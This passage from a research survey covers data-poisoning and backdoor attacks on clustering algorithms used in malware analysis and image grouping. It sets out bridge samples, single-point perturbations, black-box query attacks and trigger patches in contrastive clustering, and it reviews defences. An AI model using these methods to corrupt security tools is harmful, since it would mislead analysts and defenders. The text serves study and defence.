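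In their slides, *Immunity from antimalware automation attacks*, the same two Microsoft researchers, Batchelder and Jia (2013), counted about 300 crafted clean files between 6 March and 12 April, and then about 2,000 crafted junk files from 29 April onwards. The files entered through VirusTotal, and many companies passed them on and added detections for them. Two of the files turned up in the August test set of AV-Test, an independent testing laboratory.

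Other companies besides Microsoft were victims. Kaspersky Lab (2015) stated that an unknown source had uploaded bad files to VirusTotal in 2012 and caused false alarms at several companies, including Kaspersky itself. It was responding to a Reuters article in which former Kaspersky employees alleged that the company had secretly tricked its competitors in this way. Kaspersky denied the allegations.

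Such files do so much damage partly because companies copy each other's verdicts. KrebsOnSecurity (2015) describes an experiment that Kaspersky publicised in 2010. A German computer magazine created ten harmless files and told VirusTotal that Kaspersky detected them as malicious. Within a week and a half, as many as 14 other companies had declared them dangerous. More recently, Lan, Demetrio and colleagues showed how an attacker could plant small malicious patterns in harmless programs so that antivirus engines mislabel them, then use those labels to poison classifiers.

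The known case closest to the AISec attacks is in MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Researchers at the security company McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of one ransomware family and found that someone had submitted many samples of it to VirusTotal within a short time. The samples' code was 74 to 98% similar, and all had the same compile time. Somebody had used a tool to generate mutants of a single original file. Some of the mutants would not run but were still counted as members of the family. The person responsible and the motive remain unknown.

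All these incidents involved detection patterns or family labels, and none of the reports describes an attack on a clustering algorithm. They do confirm that outsiders can get crafted samples into shared collections, and that the samples need not be malicious or even working programs. Behavioural clustering is somewhat better protected against programs that don't run, because they leave almost nothing to record. But the ransomware mutants stood out because there were so many of them and their compile times were identical, whereas the attack on Malheur did most of its damage with only about 30 samples, no two of which had the same features.

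## Do the findings hold for other algorithms, weaker attackers and defended systems?

In 2013, Biggio and colleagues warned against generalising from their results, because single linkage is unusually sensitive to individual points. They thought algorithms based on averages or the density of the data might resist poisoning better. Researchers have since attacked several such algorithms, but often with different methods and assumptions about the attacker, so only some of the results are directly comparable.

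### Complete linkage and DBSCAN

Complete linkage measures the distance between two clusters by their farthest members, and a bridge does not bring those any closer. But an attacker can still split a cluster. In the earlier example, the five points are at 0, 1, 3, 9 and 10.5, with the cut at 4. An extra point at 5.5 is 2.5 away from the point at 3, while the farthest member of {0, 1} is 3 away. The algorithm therefore pairs the point at 3 with the attack point, and the original cluster {0, 1, 3} breaks up.

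Mequanint and Pelillo worked with Biggio and others from the 2013 team on *Poisoning Complete-Linkage Hierarchical Clustering* (2014), which presents an attack designed for this algorithm. They found it effective on artificial data, malware and handwritten digits. Switching Malheur to complete linkage would probably stop the bridge attack, but not an attacker who adapted to the change.

DBSCAN, a widely used density-based algorithm, has two settings, a distance ε and a number minPts. A point is a core point if at least minPts points, counting itself, lie within ε of it. The algorithm puts core points in the same cluster if they lie within ε of each other, and it treats isolated points as noise. A single attack point is therefore less useful as a bridge between clusters. Suppose two clusters on a line have points 0.2 apart and a gap of 1.8 between them, with ε at 1 and minPts at 5. An attack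 point in the middle of the gap has only three points within ε, itself and the nearest point on either side, so it is not a core point and does not connect the clusters. Three attack points in the same place have five points within ε, so they are core points and connect the clusters. The attack works on the same principle against DBSCAN but needs more samples.

Crussell and Kegelmeyer demonstrated an attack of this kind in *Attacking DBSCAN for Fun and Profit* (2015). According to Villani and colleagues, their attack also creates bridges between clusters. A more recent algorithm, HDBSCAN*, can find clusters of different densities and sets suitable values of ε automatically. With minPts set to 1, it behaves much like single linkage.

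### k-means and Ward's method

K-means divides the data into a fixed number of clusters and is designed to minimise the total squared distance between points and their cluster centres. Ward's method builds a tree, as single linkage does, but at each step makes the merger that increases this total least. Both depend on averages, so no single point can connect two clusters, though it can shift the border between them.

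Chhabra, Roy and Mohapatra (2019), in *Strong Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Unsupervised Machine Learning Models*, altered a small number of samples near a border between clusters. This caused digit images to be misclustered by k-means, Ward's method, complete linkage and Gaussian mixtures, which model each cluster as a bell-shaped cloud. In a demonstration on 5,000 artificial points, they altered 50 and reported a clustering distance d<sub>c</sub> of 730.87. With two clusters, that value means 54 points changed cluster, so at least four of them were points the attacker had not altered.

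The same researchers then made this side effect the aim of an attack. In *Suspicion-Free Adversarial Attacks on Clustering Algorithms*, Chhabra, Roy and Mohapatra (2019) altered only one sample, and limited the change so that the sample would not look like an outlier. Moving one point can make others change clusters, as a small example shows. For points at 0, 3, 4, 6, 7 and 8, the best division into two clusters is {0, 3, 4} and {6, 7, 8}. Suppose the attacker moves the point at 3 to 7. The total squared distance from the cluster centres is then 10 if the point at 4 stays with 0, but 9.2 if it joins the points on the right, so it changes clusters even though the attacker didn't move it. Chhabra and colleagues proved that such spill-over can occur in k-means.

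In their tests of Ward's method on handwritten digits, altering one image moved between 2 and 24 of the 354 to 400 images to a different cluster, counting the altered one. With k-means, altering one sample moved 2 of 140 wheat seeds and 5 of 400 recorded hand postures. The largest effect involved about 7% of the samples, whereas a single bridge can merge two entire clusters under single linkage. This fits the expectation that averages limit the damage, but the comparison is inexact because these tests altered a sample, while bridging adds one.

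### Six algorithms under the same attack

Villani and colleagues made a more direct comparison using their own method, Sonic, which alters existing samples and searches for harmful changes by trial and error. It keeps the more successful attempts, combines them, and adds random changes that push samples towards a neighbouring cluster. Sonic uses FISHDBC, an approximation of HDBSCAN* that can add samples to an existing clustering, so it doesn't have to cluster all the data again for each attempt. This made the search 27 times faster when the attacker altered 1% of 4,000 digit images.

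The researchers then gave the altered data to six algorithms, including average linkage, which uses the mean distance between the members of two clusters. The table gives the adjusted mutual information (AMI) between the clusterings before and after the attack, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. "Transferred" attacks come from the search using FISHDBC. "Direct" attacks come from a slower search using the target algorithm itself, and their scores are calculated here from the published differences.

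| Algorithm | 1% altered, transferred | 1% altered, direct | 10% altered, transferred | 10% altered, direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single linkage | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| DBSCAN* | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| HDBSCAN* | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Complete linkage | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| Average linkage | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| Ward's method | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.69 | 0.65 |

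(DBSCAN* is a variant of DBSCAN that treats points at the edge of a dense region as noise. The attacker could change each feature by at most 0.2 in the 1% test and 0.5 in the 10% test. The data are probably MNIST digits: the captions of both published tables name a collection of newsgroup texts, but the paper's text says that one of the experiments used MNIST.)

The 2013 expectation was therefore about half right. Complete linkage and methods that use averages held up much better than single linkage, but DBSCAN* did almost as badly. The score for single linkage is hard to interpret because it is the same for both sizes of attack. The smaller attack may already have done all the damage possible, or single linkage may have clustered the data poorly even before the attack. Villani and colleagues don't report how well it grouped the clean data.

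The more resistant algorithms were not safe either. In the other experiment, Ward's method still scored 0.93 after the larger transferred attack, but only about 0.58 after the direct one. The search also favours moves that help to merge clusters, so complete linkage may be more vulnerable to an attack designed for it, like Mequanint and Pelillo's.

### Attackers who know less

Sonic's attacker knows which algorithm the defender uses. *A black-box adversarial attack for poisoning clustering* (Cinà, Torcinovich and Pelillo, 2020) describes an earlier attack in which the attacker can only submit data to the algorithm and see the resulting clusters. The attack adds noise to chosen samples from one cluster to move them towards another cluster's centre. After each query, it mixes the latest noise pattern with an earlier one, favouring earlier patterns that did more damage, and makes further random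 changes. The main tests allowed 110 queries.

Cinà and colleagues attacked Ward's method, k-means++ (k-means with a better choice of starting centres) and spectral clustering, which treats the data as a network and divides it where the connections are weak. On images of clothing and on photographs, all three produced worse clusters as the noise increased. On newsgroup texts, the attack also worked against systems that run k-means or spectral clustering several times and keep the best result. The attack worked about as well when its objective was d<sub>c</sub> as it did with two other measures. That test used two clusters of 800 images each, so it could not show much about how sensitive d<sub>c</sub> is to cluster size.

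Cinà and colleagues also repeated the one-sample experiments of Chhabra and colleagues, using 20 to 150 queries. The next table compares the two methods when Cinà and colleagues allowed only half as large a change to any one feature. Their figures are averages over 20 runs.

| Data | Algorithm | Samples moved, Chhabra and colleagues | Samples moved, Cinà and colleagues | Features altered, Chhabra and colleagues | Features altered, Cinà and colleagues |
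|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 3 and 2 | Ward | 2 | 12 | 413 | 151 |
| MNIST, 4 and 1 | Ward | 11 | 9.1 | 152 | 117 |
| UCI digits, 9 and 8 | Ward | 21 | 21 | 54 | 12 |
| UCI digits, 4 and 1 | Ward | 24 | 24 | 14 | 13 |
| Wheat seeds | k-means | 2 | 2 | 7 | 3 |
| Hand postures | k-means | 5 | 5 | 9 | 1 |

The newer attack usually moved at least as many samples with fewer changes. It also kept pixel values within their valid range, which the older one did not always do. When Cinà and colleagues forced the older attack to stay within that range, the number of samples it moved for the MNIST digits 4 and 1 fell from 11 to 9. But they did not try to keep the altered sample from looking like an outlier, which was a central aim of the older attack.

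This attack differs from the 2013 one in more than how much the attacker knows. The attacker alters samples already in the data instead of adding new ones, and in the clothing tests could alter up to 60% of one cluster, or 30% of all the images. The attacker also still needs the data, which a malware author attacking Malheur is unlikely to have in full.

Cinà and colleagues addressed that problem in one further test. They took two separate random samples of 1,600 clothing images, designed the attack on one and evaluated it on the other. The attack still made the clusters worse. However, both samples contained only ankle boots and shirts from the same collection, whereas a malware author may have a much less accurate idea of an analyst's data.

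### Backdoors in learned features

In all these attacks, the features were fixed before the clustering began. In deep clustering, a neural network learns the features as well, which gives an attacker another target. Contrastive clustering, a common form of deep clustering, trains the network to represent two differently cropped or recoloured copies of each image alike and put them in the same cluster.

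Zhou, Zhuo and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Backdoor Attack on Deep Contrastive Clustering*, added a small coloured patch, which can be visible, to some of the training images. The patch often survives the cropping and recolouring done during training, so the network learns to treat it as a meaningful feature. Images without the patch still go mostly into the right clusters, but adding the patch to a new image can put it in the wrong one.

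The researchers gave each class of images its own patch during training, then tested the network on images with a different class's patch. The table shows the percentage of images in the right cluster, without and with the patch.

| Training images poisoned | ImageNet-10 | ImageNet-Dogs | STL-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 88.9 / 86.8 | 40.5 / 16.7 | 78.7 / 9.3 |
| 10% | 88.4 / 73.3 | 25.1 / 10.1 | 76.5 / 10.4 |
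| 15% | 88.8 / 61.8 | 37.2 / 9.6 | 75.1 / 9.6 |
| 20% | 90.2 / 58.4 | 35.1 / 7.2 | 74.5 / 8.4 |

Adding a patch lowered accuracy by at most half a percentage point when the network was trained only on clean images, so the damage came from training on poisoned data. At 10% poisoning, the attack also worked on three other contrastive clustering methods, whose accuracy on ImageNet-10 fell from about 90% to between 29% and 71%.

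The STL-10 figures exaggerate the damage somewhat. With ten clusters and ten classes, the best matching of clusters to classes always gives an accuracy of at least 10%. Three of the four results with the patch are lower, so the researchers presumably kept the matching from the clean images. Some of the errors may therefore be images that stayed together but moved to a different cluster. But the adjusted Rand index, which ignores the names of the clusters, also fell from 61.6 to 17.6 at 10% poisoning, so the groups themselves were badly disrupted.

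An attacker would have to know roughly which images belong together to give each class its own patch. Poisoning only one class of ImageNet-10 avoids most of this work but was less effective, with an accuracy of 80.5% on images with the patch. Unlike the AISec poisoning attacks, this attack aims to misplace images with the patch and leave the rest mostly alone, which makes it closer to obfuscation.

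Zhou and colleagues tested a defence against their own attack on ImageNet-10. They retrained the poisoned network to imitate a clean one, using hand-checked clean images equal to about 10% of the data. Accuracy on images with the patch rose from 73.3% to 85.8%, close to the 89.0% of a network that was never poisoned. But the method requires a clean network, and a defender who has one might use it instead.

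### Defences for conventional clustering

In *Detecting Poisoning Attacks on Hierarchical Malware Classification Systems*, Guralnik, Moran and colleagues (2017) proposed a defence for single linkage that rejects a new sample if it would change the existing hierarchy too much.

To measure the change, they used the fact that single linkage depends only on the shortest set of links connecting all the points. These links form a tree, and many different trees can lead to the same dendrogram. If N trees fit the dendrogram of n points, its entropy is

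−(1/n) log(N / n<sup>n−2</sup>),

where n<sup>n−2</sup> is the number of all possible trees. A detailed hierarchy fits few trees and has high entropy. If there is no hierarchy at all, every tree fits and the entropy is 0.

The earlier example with points at 0, 1, 2 and at 3.8, 4.8, 5.8 shows how this detects a bridge. To disregard small changes, the defender ignores merges at a distance of 1 or less. Each group of three points then allows three trees, and nine possible links connect the groups, so 3 × 3 × 9 = 81 of the 1,296 possible trees fit. The entropy is about 0.46. After the attacker adds the bridge at 2.9, every merge is at a distance of 1 or less, so every possible tree fits and the entropy drops to 0.

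Guralnik and colleagues tested the defence on two small sets of artificial data. One had 60 points in two banana-shaped groups, and the other had 51 points in clusters nested inside larger clusters. Each run began with a random 75% of the points as trusted data. New points then arrived one at a time, and each had a 25% or 50% chance of being an attack point. The defence worked very well on the nested clusters but less well on the banana-shaped groups, where single linkage may not find a clear hierarchy. The scoring was also lenient, because missing an attack point counted as a success if the point affected only parts of the tree that the detector was set to ignore.

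They intended to test the defence against Bridge (Best), but couldn't tell exactly how Biggio and colleagues had implemented it, so they wrote their own version. Their version considers the midpoint of every link in the shortest tree, not just the links between the current clusters. For each candidate, it finds the cut at which the clusterings before and after adding that point differ least, then chooses the candidate for which this difference is largest. It measures the difference by counting the pairs on which the clusterings disagree. It doesn't take the square root of this count, but that doesn't affect the choice. The attack is clearly similar to the original, but the results don't show directly how the defence would perform against the 2013 implementation.

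For a malware collection, the need for trusted starting data may be a bigger problem. A genuine new sample can also connect two clusters, for example if it combines code from two families, and the defence would reject it.

In *Adversarial Clustering*, Wei, Xi and Kantarcioglu (2018) assumed that attackers would fill the gaps between normal and malicious items, and tried to find the regions that an analyst could still trust. Their algorithm needs a few labelled examples. It groups the data once with these labels and once without, then compares the results to find where normal and malicious items overlap. It then draws "defensive walls" around the centres of the normal regions and leaves everything outside for closer inspection. Wei and colleagues compare this to airport security, where a few passengers use a fast lane and everyone else goes through the full check.

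They evaluated the algorithm on simulated data and network intrusion records. It suits problems like intrusion detection, where most items are harmless and the analyst wants to know which ones to trust. It would help less with Malheur's task, because a malware collection has no normal region to protect and the analyst needs to tell malicious families apart.
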